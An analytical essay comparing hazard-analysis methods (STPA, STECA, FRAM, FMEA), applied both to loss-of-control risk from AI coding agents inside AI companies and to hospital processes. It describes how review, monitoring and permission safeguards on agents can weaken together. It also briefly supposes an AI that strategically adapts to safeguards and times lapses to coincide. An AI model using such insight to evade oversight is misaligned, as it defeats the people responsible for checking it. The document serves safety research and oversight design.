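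In June 2026 Aurelio Carlucci, Sean Fillingham, James Walpole and Jakub Kryś applied three hazard analysis methods to this situation in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*. They use *loss of control* to mean that people can no longer reliably limit, check, undo or stop an AI's changes in time to prevent serious harm. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes the use of established safety methods on the most advanced AI as "comparatively limited".

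Carlucci and colleagues studied a generic AI company, which they reconstructed from what AI developers have published about their safeguards. They assumed that most of these safeguards work. For example, people normally review the agent's code before it is added to the company's shared code, and automated monitors examine what the agent did. The researchers asked whether serious risks remain even so. They didn't try to calculate probabilities, because no catastrophe of this kind has happened. They also didn't use FMEA, which they considered less suited to emergent hazards, although the team behind the Radiation Planning Assistant had used it to find one.

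### One finding each from STECA and STPA

STECA (Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis) is a relative of STPA for systems that exist mainly on paper. Fleming and Leveson (2015), in *Including Safety during Early Development Phases of Future Air Traffic Management Concepts*, designed it to check a *concept of operations*, a document that describes who will do what once a system is running. The analyst works out from the text who controls what and with what feedback, then checks three things. Somebody must be responsible for preventing each hazard and have no other goals that conflict with doing so. Each controller must have the power and the information to do the job. Two controllers must not be able to give contradictory orders.

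Fleming and Leveson tried this on an American plan for future air traffic. The plan required controllers to keep aircraft apart and to keep each aircraft on its agreed path. If another aircraft is in the way, a controller who pursues the second goal will violate the first. Fleming and Leveson therefore added a requirement that separation always comes first. An earlier, conventional analysis of the same plan had listed "Human error" as a cause, which is too general to guide design.

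AI companies don't publish a concept of operations, so Carlucci and colleagues wrote one from safety frameworks, risk reports and current law. It names an executive who can approve temporary internal use of a model before its full audit. It says the company can pause or restrict a model if confidence in it drops, but not who decides, so in an emergency several managers might each wait for another to act.

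The gap is a little narrower than the study suggests. According to its table, the same executive can "authorise or restrict" the scope of deployment, so the main thing missing is a named person who can stop a model already in use. A company may well have such a person without having said so publicly. The researchers accept this and treat it as something for companies to clarify.

The STPA part covers the order to stop an agent. One unsafe control action is that the safety team gives this order after the agent has done damage, either because the alert sat in a queue or because the procedure for deciding took too long. Where a company has published a figure, a person reviews a flagged session about 30 minutes after it ends. Automated systems may have picked up and used the agent's code by then, so the order can come too late even if everyone meets the 30-minute target.

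This finding, like the late safety requirements in the text-to-image study, follows almost automatically from STPA's categories. It is easier to check, though, because a company can compare the 30 minutes with the time its agent's changes take to spread.

### The six functions

For the FRAM part, the researchers modelled the work as six functions.

| Function | Carried out by | Ordinary variation |
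| --- | --- | --- |
| Develop software with the agent | Developer | Requests range from precise to vague, and developers approve some of the agent's actions without reading them |
| Generate and run code | Agent | Code ranges from correct to subtly wrong, and its explanations from accurate to misleading |
| Integrate changes into the shared code | Automated tests, an AI reviewer and a human reviewer | Human review ranges from careful to cursory |
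| Monitor the agent | Automated monitors and analysts | Risk scores vary in accuracy and may arrive after the company has accepted the change |
| Provide computers and networks | Platform engineers | Background, assumed constant |
| Set policies and permissions | Safety team, managers and engineers | Background, assumed constant during any one task |

Several couplings matter here. The reviewer must combine input from the developer, the agent, the monitors and the policies into one decision to accept or reject. The policies guide all four working functions at once. There is also a loop, because the shared code the agent reads before its next task includes its own earlier work.

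From these couplings the researchers derived four patterns in which control could weaken although nothing has failed.

### When review hours stay fixed

They call one of these *correlated control drift*. Over some months the company grants a few exceptions to its permission rules, drops alert rules that have never caught anything, and leaves its review requirements alone while the number of code changes grows. Each decision is reasonable. But they all respond to the same pressures, such as deadlines and tiresome false alarms, so the safeguards all loosen together. (For this pattern, the researchers had to stop treating the policies as constant.)

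A hypothetical example shows why it matters that the safeguards loosen together. Each week, a department has 100 hours for reviewing code and receives 200 changes, so each change gets 30 minutes. Four of the 200 contain a serious mistake. Reviewers catch 80% of these, and the monitoring staff later catch half of the rest.

Then the agent triples the number of changes, and nobody hires more reviewers. Each change now gets 10 minutes of review, and reviewers catch only 40% of the serious mistakes. The monitoring staff also have three times as much to follow up, so they raise the alert threshold and catch 20% of what gets past review instead of 50%.

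| Per week (invented) | Before | Three times the changes, safeguards as before | Review weaker | Review and monitoring weaker |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Changes | 200 | 600 | 600 | 600 |
| Serious mistakes | 4 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Missed by reviewers | 20% | 20% | 60% | 60% |
| Of those, missed by monitoring | 50% | 50% | 50% | 80% |
| Mistakes nobody notices | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 | 5.8 |

Tripling the number of changes would by itself triple the unnoticed mistakes, and keeping the safeguards as they were would take 300 hours of review a week. But the increase also weakens both review and the monitoring that was supposed to back it up, so unnoticed mistakes rise 14-fold, from one every two and a half weeks to more than one every working day.

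The department could instead review 200 changes properly and let the other 400 through. If it chose the 200 at random, 8.8 serious mistakes a week would get through, compared with 7.2 under the ten-minute reviews. If it could pick out the riskiest 200, and these contained 9 of the 12 mistakes, only 4.8 would get through. But then no reviewer would open the 400 changes that somebody had sorted as probably harmless, which is how the trouble with the scan list began.

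Something similar has happened at a real company, though not an AI developer. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a mid-sized business software firm whose technology chief had told engineers to double their output with AI. The number of changes grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of human reviewers grew only 1.5 times. The share of changes reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that got a written comment from a person fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated review rose from about 19% to 84%.

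For every 100 changes the firm used to make, it now made 310. Roughly 99 of these had no human review, compared with 11 before. People commented on about 65 changes, up from 39, but the total number of changes grew faster.

Human review declined much as the FRAM pattern predicts, but the expected damage didn't appear. The firm had to undo a slightly smaller share of changes, and fixes to accepted changes did not become relatively more common. Perhaps the automated reviewers made up for the missing human ones, or perhaps the people who approved changes without comment had never caught much. He and colleagues warn that their measures can miss defects, incidents and code that is becoming harder to maintain. The study also has no data on permissions or the monitoring of agents, so it can't show whether several safeguards weakened together.

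Relying on AI reviewers to close the gap would be rash. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company. Those who used AI for reviewing had no less difficulty keeping up than those who didn't. This is only a correlation, and the developers with the most to review may be the most likely to try AI.

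### New models and old standards

In the pattern called *model swap discontinuity*, the company upgrades the model behind its agent. The agent can suddenly do more and makes different mistakes, but the alert thresholds and the reviewers' habits still suit the old model.

*Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) compared five coding agents on open-source projects and found a fourfold difference in how often their code showed signs of badly handled passwords or access keys. Claude Code's changes were typically about eight times the size of the other agents' changes. A company that switched agents could suddenly give its reviewers very different work. However, these agents come from different makers and may have received different tasks, so upgrading from one version of an agent to the next could change the work much less.

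The change may also be more gradual than the pattern's name suggests. At the firm that He and colleagues studied, developers adopted each new model over several months. An AI company could adopt models faster, since it can give its staff a new model before anyone has fully tested it.

*Codebase saturation* develops more slowly. The agent writes code, tests and documentation, the company accepts them, and the agent later uses them as a guide. Suppose the agent tends to leave out a certain security check. Its tests don't cover the check either, and after a year most of the code lacks it. A reviewer who compares a new change with the existing code will find nothing unusual.

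The conditions for this hazard can arise quickly. At He's firm, AI-written changes went from almost none to about 90% of the total in little more than a year. The hazard also requires reviewers to let faulty tests through, and there is some evidence that they would. Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, showed 86 programmers short functions with AI-written assertions, which are statements that a function's result must satisfy. One function returns the items that two lists share, without repeats. A plausible but wrong assertion for it rejects the right answer if the first list contains a shared item twice.

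The programmers accurately judged 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, about what they would have got by guessing, and they were about equally confident in both cases. The assertions came from much older models, and the programmers were working on unfamiliar exercises rather than their own company's code. Nobody seems to have measured the whole feedback loop, in which an agent's old mistakes make its new ones look normal.

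### The agent's own explanation

An agent submits its code with an explanation of what the code does and why. In *rationale-anchored review*, the reviewer reads this explanation before or alongside the code, and then tends to check that the two agree instead of working out independently whether the code is right. Carlucci and colleagues think this also affects careful reviewers with plenty of time. If so, hiring more reviewers won't fix it. It can happen without any deception, since the agent may have mistakenly judged a security check redundant and given a convincing reason for removing it.

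Kaufman and colleagues tested something close to this by adding explanations to some of their assertions. Overall, the explanations did not help. Poor ones led to less accurate judgements than good ones did, and made programmers more confident than having no explanation (4.25 against 3.99 out of 5). In *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (2026), people trusted an AI reviewer more when its explanations appeared next to the relevant lines of code, which is good only if the AI deserves that trust.

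Of the 239 practitioners whom Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed for *Plausible Is Not Enough*, 65% said they trust AI-written changes less at first, and 61% said they want more evidence before approving them. But the paper also cites an experiment in which 385 developers had to accept or reject proposed revisions. Labelling a revision as AI-written had no clear effect on their decisions, although they accepted more of the wrong revisions when the code was complicated.

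There is also some evidence from real work. At He's firm, AI-written changes received about 9% more human comments than other changes and took about 20% longer to get from first review to acceptance. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), by the same group as the survey, cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-generated code went through 11.8% more rounds of human review. These findings are evidence against the idea that reviewers approve AI-written code with little scrutiny. They are weaker evidence about anchoring, because a reviewer can ask many questions about the agent's account of a problem without noticing that the account is wrong. However, in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) found that most of the AI-generated changes they examined on GitHub, a site for sharing code, received no review at all.

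A company could test for anchoring by giving two groups of reviewers the same faulty changes, one with the agent's explanation and one without. If the group with the explanation missed more faults, the company could hide it until reviewers had written down what they thought the code did. That would make reviewing harder. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), which analyses practitioners' online writing, reports that some already find AI-generated code exhausting to review because they have to reconstruct its purpose.

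### Two assumptions in FRAM

Carlucci and colleagues had to override FRAM's default assumption that technology hardly varies, because the coding agent's output varies as often and as widely as a person's, but at machine speed. An analyst of the invented hospital's triage tool would have to do the same. In an earlier FRAM model of code review, published in the *Proceedings of the 20th International Overture Workshop* (2022), people's work was expected to vary more than technology's. Carlucci and colleagues suggest that FRAM needs a new category for functions that are neither human nor technological in the usual sense.

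The triage tool is simpler because it misses about one urgent scan in ten whatever the staff do. A coding agent's error rate can change with the request, the existing code and the model version, so last month's figure may be out of date.

Replacing the interviews is harder than overriding a default. A nurse can explain why a drug had to be given before it was prescribed, but an analyst can't rely on the agent's explanations in the same way because their accuracy also varies. The analyst would probably learn more by running the same task many times under slightly different conditions.

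FRAM also assumes good faith. In Hollnagel's theory, work varies because people and systems are doing their best in imperfect conditions. An AI that strategically adapted its behaviour to the company's safeguards would not fit this description, and the researchers say their FRAM analysis does not cover one. None of the four patterns depends on the AI acting strategically, which makes them easier to believe but leaves out the kind of AI behaviour that most existing work on loss of control is about. Data on ordinary lapses would be a poor guide to that behaviour, because a strategic AI could make lapses in different safeguards coincide.

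### Would model evaluations have found these patterns?

Carlucci and colleagues write that tests of a model's capabilities, alignment or tendencies would reveal none of their findings. They argue that the findings concern the company, while a model evaluation examines only the model. They didn't run any evaluations to test this.

The argument is strong for drift, since no benchmark measures how many hours the reviewers have. It is weaker for the model upgrade, because an evaluation could show that the new model behaves differently from the old one, and the company would then only have to ask whether anyone had adjusted the safeguards. Codebase saturation is also partly testable. An evaluator could give an agent the same task in code written by people and in code written by earlier agents, and count how often it leaves out the security check in each.

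Model evaluations are also a weak comparison for FRAM, because the best evidence on thinning review and misleading explanations comes from other kinds of measurement, namely one firm's records and an experiment on programmers. Practitioners noticed without FRAM that reviewers were falling behind. One wrote in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, "The number of reviewers hasn't changed, and neither has the human attention available." FRAM adds the suggestion that review, monitoring and permissions will weaken at the same time because the same policies and pressures shape all of them. A company that watched each safeguard separately could easily overlook this, but there don't seem to be any published data on whether it happens.

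The FRAM model also describes work-as-imagined, because the researchers based it on what companies have published and didn't watch any developers or reviewers at work. They used a language model to help find couplings and suggest candidate patterns. They dropped two candidates, one because the assumed safeguards made it unrealistic and the other because it amounted to ordinary software quality management. They decline to rank the remaining hazards by likelihood or severity, and say they have not confirmed that any of them occurs.

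### What companies would have to disclose

Only the companies have the data that could settle this, so the researchers want regulators to consider requiring regular reports on how the safeguards are working. The reports would cover:

- how much of the agents' activity the monitors cover, and how long it takes to get from an alert to an intervention
- the number of agent-written changes relative to the reviewers' capacity, and the quality of a sample of reviews
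- the number and age of exceptions to permissions and to the limits on where agents can run code.

California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act require developers to publish safety frameworks, which can show that a safeguard exists, but current rules do not generally require figures showing whether it still works a year later. Since some of these figures could help an attacker, the researchers propose that the public see only totals or redacted figures, and that a designated auditor, such as a national AI safety institute, see everything in confidence.

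Much of this should be easy to collect, since He and colleagues got their review figures from records the firm already kept. But the choice of figure matters. The firm officially measured success by the number of accepted changes per engineer, which doesn't measure review. If it had reported the share of changes with a human review, 68% might have sounded acceptable, even though people had commented on only 21%.

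Review quality is the most informative item on the list, but it takes the most time to measure. In the invented department, an experienced engineer could recheck 50 of the 600 weekly changes. At 30 minutes each, this would take 25 hours, a quarter of the department's total review time, and would find a missed mistake about every other week. It would be quicker to plant mistakes, as Court and colleagues did with radiotherapy plans, and remove them before the code is used. Of 20 planted mistakes, reviewers would catch about 16 if they were still as thorough as before the agent arrived, and about 8 if they had slipped to ten-minute reviews. Reviewers would have to know about the tests, which might make them more careful, but few companies would object to that.

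## Are the findings repeatable, correct and worth the effort?

A company can test its code reviewers by planting mistakes and counting how many they catch. Hazard analysts are harder to test because nobody knows in advance how many hazards a hospital has. The simplest check is to give two teams the same process to analyze, then compare the hazards they list.

### Two teams, one process

*Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012) describes two teams that each carried out an FMEA in 2009. The teams came from two teaching hospitals in the same English NHS trust, and both analysed how staff prescribe, give and monitor vancomycin and gentamicin, antibiotics that require blood tests to get the dose right.

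The two teams divided the work into much the same five steps, and each listed 50 failures, but only 17 failures were on both lists. Their scores also differed so much that they would have chosen different problems to fix first. Some of these differences may reflect real differences between the hospitals, but the hospitals belonged to one trust and were using the same drugs.

The overlap allows a rough estimate of how much both teams missed. Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate the number of fish in a lake from two catches. The second team found 17 of the first team's 50 failures, or 34%. If it found all other failures at the same rate, its own 50 are 34% of the total:

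Total = 50 × 50 / 17 ≈ 147

The two lists together contain 83 different failures, so about 64 would be on neither. The true number could be higher, because some failures are obvious to everybody and inflate the overlap. It could also be lower if nobody noticed that the teams had described the same failure in different words.

Grabbe and colleagues cite an experiment that tested whether people get consistent results when they repeat their own analysis. Three groups applied STPA and two related methods on two separate occasions. They found the most risks with STPA, but all three methods had only weak to moderate reliability, and the differences between them were not statistically significant.

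Grabbe and colleagues think it's inappropriate to test FRAM for repeatability, because they expect two analysts to produce different models of the same work, and even one analyst to produce a different model on another day. That is a good reason to expect a poor result but a weaker reason to skip the test, since a hospital that acts on a FRAM model would want to know how different the next one might be.

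The closest thing to a repeatability figure for FRAM comes from the Scottish fluoride varnish project. Sujan and colleagues report that two researchers independently matched interview excerpts, survey results and workshop notes to the functions in the model, and agreed 84% of the time. But both worked from the same, already collected material. Two teams that chose their own interviewees and questions would probably agree less.

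### The evaluator effect

When people apply the same method to the same system and find different problems, researchers call it the *evaluator effect*. It is unsurprising in hazard analysis, because the answers to the method's questions depend on who takes part and what they have seen go wrong before.

Ashley and Armitage (2010), in *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*, had one team score the same failures twice, once by averaging the members' separate scores and once by discussing each score until they agreed. The two methods gave the failures different priorities, and the members' individual opinions varied considerably.

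Pooling several analyses helps. In *Testing the validity of the Networked Hazard Analysis and Risk Management System*, Dallat, Salmon and Goode tested one of the two methods that the STPA experiment had used for comparison. Individual participants' lists matched an expert analysis poorly, but their combined lists matched it much better.

If each team has a 34% chance of finding any given failure, as the antibiotic figures suggest, and the teams work independently, then *n* teams together find 1 − 0.66ⁿ of the failures. That is 56% for two teams, 81% for four and 92% for six. Pooling the teams' findings also combines their mistakes, so the combined list contains more items that aren't worth acting on.

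The evaluator effect makes it hard to compare methods fairly. *Using systems thinking-based risk assessment methods to assess hazardous manual tasks* (McCormack, Read and colleagues, 2023) compared four methods, including STPA and FRAM, by having a different analyst use each one. STPA did best, with the highest hit rate (the share of risks in a benchmark analysis that it found) and the second-lowest rate of false alarms. But even if the methods were equally good, STPA may have come first because its analyst was the best of the four.

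Giving every method to the same analyst creates the opposite problem, because the analyst learns about the system along the way. Someone who discovers during a FRAM interview that a colleague always stays late to clear the scan list will still know it when starting the STPA. Researchers can have half the analysts use the methods in the reverse order, which spreads this advantage more evenly between the methods but doesn't remove it.

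Experts also share what they already know, whichever method is used. A scan coordinator who is already uneasy about postponed scans will probably mention them in either an FMEA meeting or a FRAM interview. The team running that session then reports the hazard as a finding of its method. This may have happened with the infusion pump in Derby, where mostly the same people took part in the different analyses.

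### Plausible and confirmed hazards

A hazard is plausible if people who know the work agree that it could arise. To confirm it, somebody has to observe it. For the next-day list, that means finding an urgent scan that nobody read until the following day because the tool hadn't flagged it. Harm to the patient would be stronger evidence, but it isn't needed to confirm the hazard.

It is much harder to show that a prediction was wrong. If a hazard arises on average once in ten years, a hospital has about a 90% chance of not seeing it in a given year.

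Shebl and colleagues compared the two antibiotic FMEAs with the trust's incident reports from January 2006 to January 2009. Of the 22 relevant incidents, 13 (59%) were of a type that the teams had listed. Seven of the other nine were omitted doses, the most common type in the reports, which neither team had listed. The remaining two were prescriptions with the wrong route, such as an intravenous drug prescribed to be given another way.

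The incidents happened before the FMEAs, so this was not a test of prediction. That makes it more worrying that the teams overlooked omitted doses, which had already occurred in their own hospitals. An STPA team would have found it hard to overlook them, because it first asks of any action what happens if nobody takes it. But no STPA team was given the same process to analyse, and an FMEA team can easily add that question to its own procedure.

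The FMEA scores also agreed poorly with the reports. The teams expected most of the failures to happen at least once a month, whereas the staff who reported similar incidents mostly expected them about once a year. The teams rated most failures between 5 and 7 out of 10 for severity, but every matching incident had caused minor harm or none. Either the teams were too pessimistic or staff report only a small share of what goes wrong. Shebl and colleagues suggest that the teams may have imagined the worst outcome, while the reporters had seen what actually happened.

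They also asked 56 health professionals to check the FMEAs. Three replied, and one pointed out that the teams had left out checking for allergies and recording the patient's weight and age.

The Würzburg radiotherapy team has better evidence because it did its FMEA before the irregularities occurred. The closest equivalent for FRAM is the driving simulator study by Grabbe and colleagues, but the study's details are less encouraging than their verdict of "limited" validity suggests.

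They could test only two of the 285 functions in their overtaking model. In some drives, the car in front braked, accelerated and weaved. In others, the oncoming cars drove at 120 km/h instead of 100. The model predicted which of the driver's functions would change as a result, such as judging the other car's speed or keeping in lane. Forty people drove the scenarios, half with a countdown that pressed them to overtake early. These are the results for the basic scenario without the countdown.

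| | Car in front drives erratically | Oncoming cars drive faster |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Functions checked | 28 | 15 |
| Predicted to change, and did | 22 | 5 |
| Predicted to change, but didn't | 1 | 3 |
| Predicted to stay the same, but changed | 5 | 4 |
| Predicted to stay the same, and did | 0 | 3 |
| Correct predictions | 79% | 53% |

Grabbe and colleagues count 70% as sufficient, so the model passes the first test and fails the second. But 27 of the 28 functions changed in the first test and 9 of the 15 in the second. Someone who knew nothing about driving would have beaten the model both times by predicting that every function would change, scoring 96% and 60%.

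The test may be partly to blame. The drivers never repeated the undisturbed drive, so some of the "changes" may be ordinary variation between drives. The researchers acknowledge this, and they also advise against relying on the approach for final decisions about safety-critical designs.

Narrower methods have a better record. Grabbe and colleagues report that the best methods for predicting human error typically score above 0.8 on measures of validity. A person using a ticket machine can make only a limited number of mistakes, and a researcher can watch a hundred people and count their mistakes. Predictions are harder to check in wider systems, where emergent hazards mostly occur.

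### Why a longer list isn't necessarily better

Leveson and Thomas say that STPA finds more than the older methods, but in the text-to-image analyses by Rismani and colleagues, FMEA and STPA produced 47 items each, with some overlap.

These totals mean little by themselves because analysts can divide the same hazard in different ways. One team might list "an urgent scan waits overnight" once, while another lists it separately for weekdays, weekends, outages and short-staffed days. The second team may have learned something about weekends by splitting the entry, but it hasn't found four times as many hazards.

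Long lists also take time to act on. Suppose one method gives a hospital 100 items, 10 of them real hazards, and another gives it 40 items, 9 of them real. If the hospital has time to investigate 40 items and can't tell in advance which are real, it will find about 4 real hazards with the longer list and all 9 with the shorter one.

Researchers also cannot easily tell which items are real. McCormack et al. and Dallat et al. both used another analysis as the benchmark, so a "hit" means agreement with that analysis. Experts who reviewed the "false alarms" in Dallat et al. thought some might be credible risks that the benchmark had left out. An analyst who found a hazard that nobody else had thought of would have scored lower for it.

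A small overlap between two methods' findings doesn't prove that both methods are needed. *Four studies, two methods, one accident* (Jun, Waterson and Filho, 2018) compared four analyses of a ferry accident. Some used STAMP, the accident model behind STPA, and others used Accimap, a diagram that arranges an accident's causes by level, from government down to equipment. The causes found with the two methods overlapped by as little as 8%, even though all the analysts knew how the accident had ended.

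The two antibiotic teams both used FMEA, yet only 17 of their 83 failures (20%) were on both lists. So when two methods seem to find different things, the cause may be differences between the teams. To show that a second method adds something, researchers would have to compare it with a second team using the first method. Jun and colleagues do think that a more structured method like STAMP can make accident analysis more reliable.

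### What the analyses cost

*A practical guide to Failure Mode and Effects Analysis in health care* (Ashley, Armitage and Neary, 2010) advises a team to plan 10 to 15 hours of meetings for a first FMEA on a narrow topic. For a team of eight, about the average size for published healthcare FMEAs, that is 80 to 120 staff hours.

*Using Functional Resonance Analysis Methodology to identify potential safety improvements*, a 2026 study of drug infusions at a veterinary hospital, is one of the few to record how long a FRAM took. A single investigator with no formal FRAM training spent about 40 hours on the analysis, after collecting 45 survey responses. The hospital's written procedures described seven tasks, while the finished model had more than 40 functions. It showed, for example, that staff often found double-checks impractical in emergencies or out of hours.

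The investigator calls the model "extremely complex, messy and difficult to follow" and suggests that the tables behind it may be more useful. Nobody has checked whether the model is accurate or whether its recommendations make infusions safer.

| Analysis | Reported effort | Not included |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First FMEA on a narrow topic, Ashley and colleagues | 80–120 staff hours, with eight people | Preparation |
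| Update of an FMEA, Würzburg | About 100 staff hours | Preparation, roughly as long again |
| FMEA or STPA of a text-to-image system, Rismani and colleagues | 10–12 hours for one researcher | Workshops and interviews |
| FRAM of veterinary infusions | About 40 hours for one investigator | Collecting the data |
| FRAM of a neurosurgery unit, Sujan and colleagues | 320 person-hours over two months | Work after the data collection |
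| Randomised trial of emergency call alerts, Copenhagen | 16 months and 5,242 calls | Planning and analysis |

The figures cover different parts of the work, so they can't show whether FRAM takes less effort than FMEA. They do suggest that any of these analyses takes far less effort than a trial. A hospital could finish an analysis before it switches on its AI, when changes are still fairly easy to make.

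The benefit to the hospital from those hours is less certain. Sujan and colleagues looked back at five FRAM projects in healthcare, all on problems that earlier attempts had failed to solve. Three of the projects have no data on whether anything improved. One of these, at four Scottish hospitals, concerned blood samples labelled with the wrong patient's name. The researchers observed staff taking blood 50 times and interviewed 15 people, and the team proposed seven improvements. One was to repair the label printers more promptly, which seems more promising than reminding staff again to follow the rules. But the staff changed, senior managers had other priorities, and the hospitals never fully carried out the proposals.

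Another of the three, on blood thinners before surgery, ran out of research funding before anyone could follow up the results. So the lack of evidence is partly due to how hospitals and funders work, and doesn't mean that the ideas failed. The neurosurgery researchers did follow their unit after the changes, using a questionnaire-like tool that rates an organisation's resilience, which is a less direct measure of patient safety than counting injured patients.

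Even a low success rate could justify the effort. In the invented hospital, the next-day list delays one urgent scan every five working days, and one delayed patient in ten suffers lasting harm, so about five patients are harmed each year. Suppose an analysis takes 100 hours and has a 1 in 20 chance of finding a hazard like this one a year earlier than the hospital otherwise would. On average, each analysis then prevents a quarter of an injury, so preventing one injury takes 400 staff hours. Few hospitals would consider that a waste. If the chance is 1 in 2,000, preventing one injury takes 40,000 hours, and the hospital should use the time for something else. The published studies don't show which chance is closer to the truth.

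### Making judgement visible

Defenders of these methods answer most of these criticisms by saying that an analysis is supposed to depend on judgement, and that the method should make that judgement explicit. Ashley and Armitage recommend scoring by discussion for this reason. If a nurse gives a failure a 9 and a pharmacist gives it a 3, the average of 6 hides a disagreement the team ought to discuss. Sujan and colleagues likewise argue that when two analysts describe a system differently, neither analysis is necessarily bad, provided the analysts are open about their assumptions.

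This is a good defence of using the methods to start a conversation. If an antibiotic team lists 50 failures, its hospital has 50 things to discuss, and the list is useful even if another team would have listed different ones.

That argument is a poor defence of using these methods to declare a system safe. A regulator who reads that a team found no unacceptable hazards needs to know whether a second team would have found some. Going by the antibiotic figures, a second FMEA would list 33 failures that the first had missed. Writing down the reasons for a judgement lets a reader challenge only what the team recorded, which did not include the omitted doses.

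Researchers could also test the defence. If the benefit comes from getting people to talk about their work, ordinary meetings or interviews might work just as well, as Sujan and colleagues acknowledge about the fluoride project. A fair test therefore needs a comparison group that spends the same number of hours talking about its work without a method.

### A study that could settle the matter

Suppose twelve hospitals are about to introduce the same AI triage tool. At each one, four teams spend 100 hours looking for hazards. One team uses FMEA, one uses FRAM, one uses STPA, and the fourth interviews staff and discusses the work without a set method. The organisers assign trained analysts to the teams at random and vary the order in which the teams meet the staff, so that no method always gets the best analysts or the best-rehearsed answers. At four of the hospitals, a second set of teams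 repeats all four analyses to measure repeatability.

That makes 64 analyses and 6,400 hours, about a year's work for four people. Evaluators who test only the AI model also write down the problems they expect, since the aim is to find what their tests miss.

Before the hospitals switch on the tool, each team registers up to 20 predictions with an independent group. The limit is there so that no team can win by submitting a long list. For each prediction, the team must state what will happen, why, how an observer could tell, and how likely it is. For example, a team might predict with 30% confidence that within six months at least 1% of unflagged scans will wait more than 12 hours because staff have postponed them.

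The organisers can score such predictions with the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. At 30%, the team scores (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49 if the long waits appear and (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09 if they don't. A team that puts 90% on everything scores 0.81 for every event that doesn't happen, which is a heavy penalty for a false alarm.

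For the next year, observers who haven't seen the predictions go through the hospitals' records, watch the work and interview staff. They record every hazard they can confirm, including those that nobody predicted. Without the unpredicted hazards, the study could show which predictions came true but not how many hazards the teams had missed. If a prediction concerns something the observers haven't looked for, somebody has to check it before it counts as a false alarm.

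A hospital can make a correct prediction look wrong by acting on it. For example, if the hospital reads about the next-day list and introduces a maximum waiting time, the long waits never appear. The organisers could therefore give the analyses to six of the hospitals, chosen at random, and score the predictions at the other six. Comparing the two groups would also show whether having the analyses makes a hospital safer. A safety board would have to read all the predictions and step in at any hospital where a patient might be seriously harmed, so the study should score early signs, such as postponed scans, rather than wait for an injury.

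If the six hospitals that don't see the analyses each have ten confirmed hazards, the teams will have 60 to find. If one method found 42 and another found 30, the difference would be suggestive but not conclusive, especially since hospitals using the same tool will share many hazards. A convincing answer would probably require more hospitals or a second AI tool.

The most informative comparison may be between teams that used the same method. If the findings of two FRAM teams at one hospital differ as much as those of a FRAM team and an FMEA team, the choice of method matters less than the choice of people, and a hospital would do better to pay for a second team than for a more sophisticated method. If teams without a method find as many confirmed hazards as the others, hospitals can skip the training.

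AI companies could run a version of this study on their coding agents. A team might predict that within a year the company will review a smaller share of its changes and raise its alert thresholds, then check the prediction against company records. Nobody could score a prediction of a catastrophic loss of control this way, because both worried and relaxed analysts would expect a year without a catastrophe.
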